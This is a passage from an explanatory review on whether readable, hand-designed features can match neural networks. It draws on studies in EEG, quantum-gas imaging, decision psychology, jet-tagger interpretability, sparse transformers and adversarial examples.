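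Gemein and colleagues expect accuracy to level off near 90%, because in older studies two neurologists agreed on only 86% to 88% of recordings. Two earlier networks that used pretraining and additional recordings reached 87.3% and 89.1%. The better one classified about nine more recordings correctly than the electrode approach did.

### Pretrained models for brain signals

Since then, researchers have trained large networks on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG and adapted them to tasks like this one. The results on the Temple recordings are mixed. *B[FM]²* (2026) lists a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal cases) of 0.832 for REVE, a leading pretrained model, and 0.764 for EEGNet, a small network without pretraining. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) gives these accuracies:

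| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CSP with a linear classifier | Signal strength in a few combinations of electrodes | 66.0% |
| EEGNet | Small network | 77.0% |
| EEGPT | Pretrained network | 77.7% |
| ShallowConv | Small network | 79.8% |
| CBraMod | Pretrained network | 80.0% |

ShallowConv scores almost as high as the best pretrained model here. Its designers modelled it on a hand-designed method and built it to measure the strength of waves in frequency bands, the same kind of quantity that Gemein and colleagues computed directly. So knowing which quantities matter can replace a great deal of pretraining. CSP's low score is weak evidence about hand-designed features in general, because CSP uses far fewer of them than Gemein and colleagues did.

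None of this shows that the gap has reopened. Many recent scores are for short pieces of a recording. *CSBrain* (2025), for example, cuts the data into ten-second samples. Ten seconds from an abnormal recording may look normal, so such scores are naturally lower than Gemein and colleagues' scores for whole recordings. Published results for the same model also vary. CBraMod's balanced accuracy is 0.789 in *CSBrain* and 0.829 in *B[FM]²*. On whole recordings, *NeuroAtlas* (2026) gives REVE an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.852 for a network designed to detect seizures. Settling the question would require testing REVE against Gemein and colleagues' features on the same whole recordings, with the same metric.

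### Waves in a quantum gas

In one recent laboratory study, the readable model outperformed the neural network. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms until it behaves like a single wave, and then create solitons in it, which are dips in density that keep their shape as they move. Spielman and Zwolak wanted to sort photographs of such clouds into three types: a dip across the whole cloud, a dip across only part of it, and a vortex, around which the atoms circulate.

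The researchers fitted a simple curve, a dip with a shoulder on each side, to the density in each photograph. Fits to the top and bottom halves of the cloud gave numbers for the dip's depth, width, position and shoulders. An EBM used 14 of these numbers, and two convolutional networks used the photographs themselves.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Partial dips found | Vortices found |
|---|---|---|---|
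| Simple network | 78.3% | 77% | 62% |
| Network designed for solitons | 87.0% | 80% | 85% |
| EBM on fitted numbers | 92.2% | 95% | 85% |

When Spielman and Zwolak added transformed copies of the rare vortex photographs to the training data, the EBM's balanced accuracy rose to 94.3%. Its curves also made sense. The position of the dip hardly affected the score, as physicists would expect, because a soliton can occur anywhere in the cloud. A deep dip in the top half counted in favour of a partial dip, because Spielman and Zwolak had flipped photographs so that partial dips always appeared at the top. This effect of the data preparation is visible in the curve.

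But the comparison favours the EBM. An earlier program had assigned the labels using numbers from the same kind of fit, so the EBM received nearly the same information that had determined the right answers. The networks had to learn it from the pixels of only a few thousand photographs, and Spielman and Zwolak did not tune them. Similarly, the named signs largely defined the grade in Koh and colleagues' study of knee X-rays.

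Their other task avoids this problem. It was to clean up photographs of the atoms by removing interference patterns caused by dust and vibration, which requires predicting how the laser light would have looked without the atoms. A linear method made this prediction by adding together a few dozen template images, which people can look at individually. A deep network was only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers tried more than 100 settings for it.

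### Risky choices

Psychologists and economists have worked on readable theories of choice for centuries, and one of these, prospect theory, was 95% complete on the data from 50 lotteries. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested such theories on nearly 10,000 different pairs of gambles, which gives a theory far more chances to fail.

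They compared classic theories with networks that had fewer and fewer constraints. One network kept the structure of expected utility theory and learned only the curve that turns money into value. The least constrained network received both gambles and directly predicted how many people would choose each. The more constrained models predicted better with little training data, but the less constrained networks predicted better with more. With the full data, they found that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which the classic theories do not allow.

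Peterson and colleagues then built a model with two curves for the value of money and two for the weight of probabilities. A small network sets the mix of curves for each pair of gambles. This model was almost as accurate as the unconstrained network. People can plot and interpret the four curves, but the rule for mixing them is a network, so the model is only partly readable.

Features from psychological theory can also do better than a network alone. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, trained boosted trees on features based on a theory of how people judge gambles. The trees predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large datasets. The features are readable, although the rule the trees learned from them is not.

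### Using a network to correct a theory

A theory can mispredict a choice because it lacks something or because the people in the experiment happened to answer unusually. To distinguish the two, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via scientific regret minimization*, look for cases where the theory disagrees with an accurate neural network rather than with the raw data.

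Suppose a theory predicts that 60% of people will choose the first option in each of two problems, and 15 out of 20 people choose it in both. The theory is off by 15 percentage points each time. A network trained on thousands of similar problems predicts 61% for the first problem and 74% for the second. The theory's first error is therefore probably due to chance, and only the second is worth investigating. Physicists use a network in the same way when they search for missing jet observables.

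Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, a huge online collection of judgements about whom a self-driving car should save. Through the disagreements, they found several patterns their readable model had missed, including how people treat criminals and how responsibility depends on age. Adding principles to the model improved its predictions, and separate experiments confirmed the patterns.

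In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used the method with a much larger network. They built their model, Centaur, by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. In one of these experiments, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts who differed in reliability.

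Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, first proposed a rule in words: people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted people's choices better than the strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In these cases, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert recommended it. The researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average, and the new rule fitted the choices about as well as Centaur.

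The network's advantage in this experiment therefore came from one rule that nobody had thought of and that can be stated in a sentence. But the experiment was very simple, with two products and a handful of positive or negative ratings. A short rule is much more likely to exist for such a task than for one with thousands of different gambles, where Peterson and colleagues still needed a network to mix their curves.

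### Features written as questions

For text, the main obstacle used to be the cost of writing features. A person can easily ask whether a sentence describes a place, but a program that answers the question by fixed rules would take a lot of work and still make mistakes. Language models can now answer such questions directly. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, describe each piece of text by a list of a model's yes-or-no answers:

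$$x = \big(a_1(\text{text}),\, a_2(\text{text}),\, \dots,\, a_m(\text{text})\big), \qquad a_i(\text{text}) \in \{0,1\}.$$

A weighted sum of the answers then makes the prediction. Benara and colleagues used this method to predict activity in different parts of the brain while people listened to stories. A language model also proposed the questions, and a selection step kept the useful ones. The method predicted brain activity better than an established readable method based on how often words occur together, and used far fewer features.

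*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that used only 35 questions and outperformed existing methods on two kinds of brain recording. Each question represents an idea about what a part of the brain responds to, so the weights also show where each idea holds.

Adding a feature now takes one sentence instead of a programming project, but calculating its values takes more computation. To answer 100 questions about each of 10,000 texts, a language model must give a million answers. Benara and colleagues reduced the computation by training a smaller model to answer all the questions in one pass.

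A feature that a large network computes can still be readable if it answers a question that people can answer themselves, and they usually agree with the network. For example, a reader can check whether a sentence describes a place without knowing how the model decided. People can't do this with the visual features in BagNets, which only the network can compute.

The model may not answer exactly the question it was asked, though, so its agreement with people has to be tested. The direct test is to replace the model's answers with people's and see whether the predictions stay as accurate. The bird attributes in concept bottleneck models did badly on a test of this kind, partly because the network's scores also contained hidden information about the species. "Does the text mention a number?" would probably pass, but "Is the text persuasive?" might not, since people often disagree about the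 answer.

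## Whether the features inside a network match human concepts

Unlike a model built on yes-or-no questions, a network trained on raw data doesn't come with features that people can check. To find out whether a jet tagger computes jet mass, or anything else physicists have a name for, researchers have to examine its activations. Its accuracy can't show this, because two models can score equally well and still decide differently, as the readable model and the image network did for W bosons.

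Researchers usually test whether activations contain information about a concept by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the concept as well as possible. Finding such information is easy, but it is weak evidence that the network uses it. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) fitted probes to a small Particle Transformer they had trained to find top quarks. After the first attention layer, where the network begins to combine information from different particles, a probe explained 97% of the variation in jet mass. Before that layer, when the network had only processed each particle separately, a probe already explained 88%, so most of the score reflects what is in the input. Showing that the network uses the information is harder, and showing that it stores the information in the form physicists would recognise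 is harder still.

### Sparse autoencoders and their controls

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead. It approximates each list of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j\,d_j, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_j \text{ above zero.}$$

Here $b$ is a fixed starting point, the $d_j$ are the dictionary's $L$ entries, each a direction, and $z_j$ is how strongly entry $j$ is active for this input. Training adjusts the dictionary until the approximation is close. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most and try to name what those inputs have in common. Neeraj and Sarkar applied this method to the Particle Transformer, which describes each particle with 128 activations. Their dictionaries had 1,024 or 4,096 entries, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 could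 be active for one particle.

A close approximation doesn't show that the entries mean anything. An untrained network, whose weights are still random, also passes on information about its input, so a dictionary can find patterns there too. Neeraj and Sarkar cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who found that standard scores for SAEs do not distinguish trained language models from random ones. The same was true for jets, where the dictionaries left 0.6% to 6.5% of the variation in the trained network's activations unexplained, compared with 0.6% to 3.7% for an untrained one.

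Neeraj and Sarkar therefore compared every result with two controls. The first was the untrained network. The second was the trained network's activations, with each of the 128 numbers shuffled separately among the particles. This shuffling keeps the range of values of each number but destroys the combinations in which the numbers occur.

### No dictionary entry passes every test

Neeraj and Sarkar counted an entry as a learned physical feature only if removing it affected the network's output, it tracked a known observable better than control entries did, and it reappeared when a new SAE was trained from a different random seed. The table shows how many entries remained as they applied these requirements in turn, across six dictionaries for the last layer that processes individual particles.

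| Requirement | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Active often enough to test | 12,211 |
| Removing the entry changes the output | 917 |
| The entry also tracks a known observable | 259 |
| A close match also exists in another dictionary | 37 |
| Dictionaries of that type also match each other better than the controls do | 16 |
| All tests passed after correction for their number | 0 |

The corrected test requires stronger evidence from each entry because some entries will pass by luck. A test that a useless entry passes 5% of the time would produce about 600 false successes among 12,211 entries. Calculating the probabilities more precisely would not have changed the result much, because at most one entry could have passed.

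That entry responds to muons, heavier relatives of the electron. It was active for 33% of muons, compared with 10% of electrons and 5% of charged hadrons (particles made of quarks) with similar momentum rank and isolation. The network probably recognises muons by their mass. When Neeraj and Sarkar set all the particle masses to zero, accuracy fell from 0.746 to 0.640. Setting only the muon masses to zero reduced accuracy by 0.016. The network had therefore come to depend on the masses, but a network trained without them might lose less accuracy, because the altered jets were unlike any in the training data.

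The dictionaries may still contain some physics despite the zero in the table. Removing an entry significantly changed the output for 7.5% of the trained network's entries, compared with 0.37% in the shuffled control and 0.27% in the untrained network. More of the trained network's entries also aligned with known observables (14.8%, compared with 4.1% and 0.05%). Entries most often failed the replication test, which eliminated 222 of the 259 that had passed the other two tests, and training on five times as many jets barely helped.

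One likely reason is that a dictionary can divide up the same information in many ways. Suppose a network stores a jet's mass and width in a plane of activations. One dictionary might describe positions in that plane with a horizontal and a vertical entry, and another with two diagonal entries. Both would work equally well, but no entry in one would match an entry in the other.

Groups of entries behaved more consistently. In nine dictionaries, Neeraj and Sarkar removed the whole group of entries that tracked jet mass best. Accuracy fell by 0.039 to 0.091, compared with 0.005 to 0.017 for random groups of the same size and similar strength. Yet in any group that gave consistent results, at most 15% of the entries had a close match in the corresponding group of another dictionary. The network relies on information about jet mass, but the individual entries depend partly on the SAE's random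 starting point. Someone who names the entries of a single dictionary therefore cannot assume that they are the network's own concepts.

### Erasing known observables

Concept erasure tests a whole concept without a dictionary. The method Neeraj and Sarkar used, LEACE, removes the part of the activations that varies with the concept and changes the rest as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu).$$

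In this formula, $\mu$ is the average of the activations. The matrix $W$ rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, $P$ keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Once the result is subtracted from the activations, no weighted sum of them can predict the concept better than always guessing the concept's average value.

Neeraj and Sarkar erased concepts from the 128 numbers that summarise the whole jet just before the final classification, then ran the rest of the network. For comparison, they erased 999 random, equally sized sets of directions.

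| Erased information | Accuracy afterwards | Average accuracy after random erasures |
|---|---|---|
| All known observables | 0.413 | 0.699 |
| Energy flow polynomials | 0.494 | 0.718 |
| $\tau_2/\tau_1$ | 0.576 | 0.692 |
| $\tau_3/\tau_2$ | 0.623 | 0.692 |
| Particle count | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| The correct class | 0.094 | 0.724 |

The network's accuracy before any erasure was 0.746, and guessing gives 0.10. Erasing the correct class reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, as expected. Erasing the jet's direction around the beam, which is irrelevant to the class, lowered accuracy no more than random erasures did. Neeraj and Sarkar also checked whether a new probe could still detect each erased concept. It detected some trace of jet mass, so they base their claim about mass on the groups of dictionary entries instead.

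The drop to 0.413 may overstate how much the network relies on the named observables. If a quantity differs between the ten classes, erasing it removes some class information, even if the network never computes that quantity. Random erasures don't control for this. The group experiment included a stricter comparison, with random groups of entries that tracked other observables. In that comparison, 11 of the 12 effects that Neeraj and Sarkar had claimed from their initial dictionaries remained.

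The remaining accuracy is also hard to interpret, because linear erasure can leave nonlinear relationships intact, such as whether a jet's mass is close to the W boson's. The 0.413 is therefore only an upper limit on how much the network uses quantities unknown to physicists.

### The network's version of jet mass

Even if a network relies on information about jet mass, it may not represent mass as physicists define it. To test this, Neeraj and Sarkar split the most energetic particle in each jet into two halves travelling in the same direction. The jet's mass should stay the same, because mass is IRC-safe. They then compared the change in the true observable with the change in a linear probe's estimate of it from the network's activations. They expressed both changes as a fraction of the observable's usual variation between jets.

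| Quantity | Change in the observable | Change in the network's version |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.00014 | 0.066 |
| Energy flow polynomials, average | 0.0000047 | 0.096 |
| $\tau_2/\tau_1$ | 0.000014 | 0.116 |
| Particle count | 0.066 | 0.093 |

When a split adds one particle to a jet, the network's version of jet mass shifts about as much as the true particle count does. The split also changed the predicted class of 7.3% of jets. Adding one very low-energy particle had a larger effect, changing 11.3% of predictions, but such particles were at the edge of the network's training data. A version of the transformer that also receives particle types and track information was much less sensitive to the added low-energy particle but reacted similarly to the split.

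The shift in mass is small compared with the probes' errors. The probes explained 55% to 93% of the variation in their observables, so even the best had a typical error of about a quarter of the usual variation between jets, roughly four times the shift. The network's version of mass can therefore be a useful approximation for most jets and still lack the property that makes true mass calculable.

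The dictionary entries did not have this property either. In an IRC-safe energy flow polynomial, the terms for the two halves add up to the original particle's term. Neeraj and Sarkar looked for entries whose activations did the same to within 10%, but the closest was off by 30%. In many jets, the split activated different entries instead of dividing the activation of the original ones. The Particle Transformer's design does not guarantee IRC safety, although physicists have built other networks that do.

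Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. The network relies heavily on information that physicists already summarise in named observables, which supports the view that readable features capture much of what matters. But it spreads this information over many directions and mixes it with particle counting, as one would expect if learned representations differed in kind from human concepts. These findings are compatible because the first is about which information the network uses and the second is about how it represents that information. A readable tagger needs only the information, so it can use the ordinary definition of jet mass. A theorist who wants to predict how the network will respond to a new kind of jet also needs to know how the network represents it.

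Individual directions can still be useful for changing a network. Neeraj and Sarkar's *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing a few SAE directions corrected a jet model's excessive response to added low-energy particles. The repair shows that the directions affect the model's behaviour, whether or not they match a concept.

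### How strong the controls are in other jet studies

Other studies have claimed a closer match with physicists' observables. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, described each jet by the sequence of splittings that produced it. They used three existing methods to score how important each splitting was to a network's decision, then averaged properties of the splittings, weighted by these scores. For Higgs bosons that decay to charm quarks, one such average correlated with $\tau_2/\tau_1$ at 0.65. They concluded that the Particle Transformer approaches "functional equivalence" with that ratio.

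The claim of near-equivalence is much stronger than the evidence. A correlation of 0.65 means a straight-line relationship explains only about 42% of the variation. The average also describes the jet's splittings directly, so it might correlate with $\tau_2/\tau_1$ even if the importance scores were random. Patel and Ganguly checked that an irrelevant angle showed almost no correlation, but they did not compare their results with those from an untrained network. They acknowledge that the network may compute something correlated with the ratio but different from it.

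In *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) give another reason for doubt. They fitted linear probes to five taggers, and the probes recovered $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ well, explaining roughly 77% to 97% of the variation. The ratios were much harder to recover, and even the best probe explained only 61% of the variation in $\tau_2/\tau_1$. The networks could still calculate the ratio at a later step, because a linear probe takes a weighted sum and cannot divide one number by another. But the result does not suggest that the networks store the ratio directly.

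In the same study, Agarwal and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can work differently inside. They tested three copies of a transformer with the symmetry of special relativity built in. The copies differed only in their random starting points and had almost identical AUCs of about 0.987. Switching off one type of internal channel throughout the network lowered the AUC by 0.22 in one copy, 0.24 in another and 0.81 in the third. An explanation of how one copy works may therefore not apply to another.

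Rai and Ganguly looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of a network's performance. Their Particle Transformer had 16 attention heads, each of which controls how much information each particle's description takes from the others. With only six heads active, the network's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953, which is 97.3% of its original value. They interpret the circuit as finding heavy pairs of prongs, especially those from the W boson inside a top jet.

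The percentage overstates how complete the circuit is, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The network with six heads ranked 4.7% of pairs incorrectly, more than twice the full network's 2.1%. Rai and Ganguly also tried 200 random sets of six heads as a control. Eight did at least as well, so the chosen set is better than most but far from unique. They did not repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

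*Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?* (Legge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained network with an untrained one. In top-quark decays that produce an electron or muon, the trained network attended to that particle more often, even without information about particle types. But attention scores can mislead about which information a network relies on. The Particle Transformer adds a term to its attention scores based on human-readable quantities for pairs of particles. In networks trained on JetClass, this term was often 10,000 times smaller than the rest of the score, yet setting it to zero cut accuracy from 0.861 to 0.405.

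A network trained without the pair term from the start reaches 0.849, so the network trained with the term depends heavily on something the task hardly requires. Similarly, a large loss after concept erasure shows that one trained network relies on the concept, but doesn't show that every accurate classifier would need it.

*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* compares the Particle Transformer with a plain transformer. It measures which pairs of particles jointly affect the output and whether the same pairs contribute most to a simple energy correlator, equivalent to the two-dot energy flow polynomial. For two-prong jets, the correlation was about 0.3 in the Particle Transformer and close to zero in the plain one. The best networks of each type had similar accuracies, 82.8% and 81.9%, so a network can be accurate without aligning with this observable.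 But the method approximated the plain transformer's responses less well, which might explain part of the difference in correlation.

### Replacing part of a network with a readable description

If researchers understand part of a network, they should be able to replace that part with their own description without losing accuracy. Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2021. They worked out how an image network detects curves, wrote the weights of similar detectors by hand, and put them into the network. Curves have a geometric definition that a programmer can write down, but most of what a language model responds to has no such definition.

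Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the same for one layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They began with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. It had 32,768 entries, 32 of which could be active at a time. Replacing one layer with this transcoder made the model about as bad at predicting text as an earlier version of the same size that had seen only 25% of the training data, and so had used about 25% of the training computation. Inserting a single SAE between layers lowered the equivalent share of training computation to about 10%.

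These losses came from the dictionaries alone, before anyone tried to describe the entries in words. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the approximation error of SAEs falls along a regular curve as training computation increases, but adds that a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. A lower error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the individual entries are better.

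Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each entry from texts that activated it. Another model read only the explanation and a new text, and predicted how active the entry would be. Paulo and Belrose adjusted these predictions so that each entry was active about as often and as strongly as the original, then fed them into the transcoder. The rewritten model performed like a version of Pythia trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the transcoder's sparse output to zero had nearly the same effect, so the explanations added almost nothing to the model's performance.

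The main problem was false alarms. Wrongly activating 1% of the inactive entries would add more than 300 to the 32 that should be active. The predictor actually recognised inactive entries only about 80% of the time, which implies roughly 6,500 false alarms. The adjustment removed many of them but also suppressed entries that should have been active. When Paulo and Belrose used a more accurate estimate of the normal activation levels, the rewritten model did better than one with the output set to zero. They suspect that more calibration data would have a similar effect, but even their main test required 327 million predictions.

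An explanation such as "words about money" may correctly describe an entry's strongest activations but still be too vague to replace the entry. A human-readable feature needs a rule that also specifies when the feature is absent. This failure is evidence only against current explanations, since longer ones that contrast similar entries might be more precise.

### Training a network to be easier to read

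Researchers can train a network with a simpler structure instead of explaining an ordinary one afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights, the strengths of the connections between units, were exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, so people can trace how information moves between them.

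They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

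The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The model then produces the matching mark. This description covers every step and, unlike an SAE, leaves no unexplained remainder.

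Gao and colleagues used their description of another circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen. The model sets the number of brackets that close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the same brackets contribute less to the average in a longer list. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a correlation with a known quantity, because the prediction would probably have failed if the account of the circuit were wrong.

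Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between readability and capability by changing the number of nonzero weights. With the total size fixed, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger model had smaller circuits and predicted code better, since the same number of connections could be spread over more units. But they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

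Researchers have begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model beside an existing network, with a translator at each layer that converts activations between the two. They train the pair so that combinations of the two models still produce the original network's output. If this worked reliably, people could study the readable model while still using the more capable one, but the results are preliminary. The translators resemble sparse autoencoders, so they may also lose information.

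A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in the ordinary models used as controls. The case for sparse models therefore depends less on 20 simple tasks, but they are still less capable than ordinary models. Since one weight can play different roles in several circuits, explaining weights one at a time may also leave the behaviour of the whole model unexplained.

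## Whether the extra accuracy is real signal or an artefact

Comparisons between readable features and networks usually treat the network's score as the target, which is fair only if the network would keep its lead in actual use. Suppose a network beats the three hand-designed features in the spam filter. It may have found a habit of spammers that nobody had described, which the readable features miss. It may rely on patterns that separate spam from other mail but that a spammer could remove by changing a few characters. Or all the spam in the collection may have passed through one server that marks every message, so the network detects that mark and fails on spam from anywhere else. Its score on test messages from the same collection could look equally good in all three cases.

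### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often affect patterns that really do help to predict the label. Many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the networks.

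They call a feature useful if it points towards the right class on average, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the conditions are

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature's value for picture $x$, $\delta$ is any change within a small limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. Suppose a feature's value averages 0.3 in the direction of the correct label, and an invisible change to each picture can shift it by 0.5. An ordinary network gains from using the feature, but an attacker can lower that average to −0.2.

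To find out whether such fragile features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training picture and change the pixels slightly until the network assigns the picture to that class. A dog still looks like a dog, but the network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat".
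4. Train a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

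CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The result for fixed targets is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something useful from changes that people can't see.

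The experiment shows that the patterns are invisible to people, but a feature can be readable without being visible, as $\tau_3/\tau_2$ is in a jet. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyes aren't sharp enough or they can't grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Only the second explanation would be a serious obstacle to readable features. There is some evidence that fine detail matters. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found that networks can learn to classify photographs using only the part of the image that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. A short formula can isolate that part, but it doesn't describe what the network finds there.

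### Disagreements about the invisible patterns

When the target classes are random, altering a picture can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the random-target pictures, the classifier was 23.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-target pictures, it was 6.8% accurate, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the fixed-target pictures is therefore stronger evidence for fragile features than the 63.3%.

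Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Only 0.8% of these changes produced the same mistake in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of standard ones. A network trained on the resulting pictures, each given a fixed wrong label, classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with standard changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that flaws in a network can cause adversarial examples. They had claimed only that useful features also cause some, so fixing the flaws would not remove all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that use fragile features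 from "adversarial bugs".

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether fragile features help with anything besides predicting labels in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made two versions of a photograph collection, one with only robust features and one with only fragile features. They trained networks on each version without labels, for example by having the network remove noise from pictures. They then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's activations could classify pictures. With noise removal, training on the robust version gave 86% of the accuracy of training on ordinary pictures, and training on the fragile version gave 14%. With training on labels, the figures were 88% and 65%.

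Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They have good evidence that these features contain little general information about a picture. But the gaps between readable models and networks are mostly in how accurately they predict labels, and fragile features help with that.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that is more favourable to readable features. They start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have units. The directions of different features must then overlap. If 100 other features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the activation for "cat" by 1, although each contributes only 0.01. The change to the picture looks like noise because it combines many small, unrelated changes.

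Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training a network to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of this training, and they had to estimate superposition from how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations. If they are right, a pattern that looks meaningless may be a mixture of features that people could name individually.

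### How much accuracy depends on fragile features

Developers can discourage a network from using fragile features through adversarial training, in which they repeatedly alter the training pictures to cause mistakes but keep the correct labels. The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures gives a rough idea of how much those features contributed. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected such results. On ImageNet, networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel were 50% to 84% accurate on ordinary pictures and 26% to 64% accurate on pictures altered to cause mistakes. A reference network without this training was 93.6% accurate on ordinary pictures. The loss was still substantial when the two networks had the same architecture.

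The trade-off between accuracy and robustness varies with the data and the type of change. When the limit applied to the total change in a CIFAR-10 picture rather than to each pixel, some robust networks were about as accurate as the reference network. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. The loss of accuracy may also overstate the value of fragile features because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, if resisting attacks requires less superposition, the network can store fewer features of any kind.

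### Particle masses left in simulated jets

A network can also learn from information that exists only because of how researchers made the dataset. Neeraj and Sarkar found a case of this in JetClass, the simulated jets on which the Particle Transformer beat 108 readable observables by 0.146 in accuracy. That transformer receives no particle types but can infer some of them from the particles' masses, which affect the simulated energies:

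$$E = \sqrt{p^2 + m^2}.$$

A pion and a kaon, two kinds of particle made of quarks, have masses of 0.140 and 0.494 GeV. At a momentum of 2 GeV, their energies are 2.005 and 2.060 GeV. Large general-purpose detectors can rarely tell the two apart at such momenta.

Neeraj and Sarkar gave the particles new masses, recalculated their energies and left their momenta unchanged. They did this for the transformer without particle types and for a version that also receives each particle's type and track displacement.

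| Change to the jets | Accuracy lost without particle types | Accuracy lost with particle types |
|---|---|---|
| All masses set to zero | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| Masses shuffled among the particles in each jet | 0.115 | 0.026 |

The version with particle types depends much less on the masses, which suggests that the version without types uses masses mainly to infer them. An experiment could obtain some of this information, since detectors can recognise muons. The accuracy gained by distinguishing kaons and protons from pions is more clearly an artefact. When Neeraj and Sarkar gave kaons and protons the pion's mass, the transformer without particle types lost 0.022 in accuracy.

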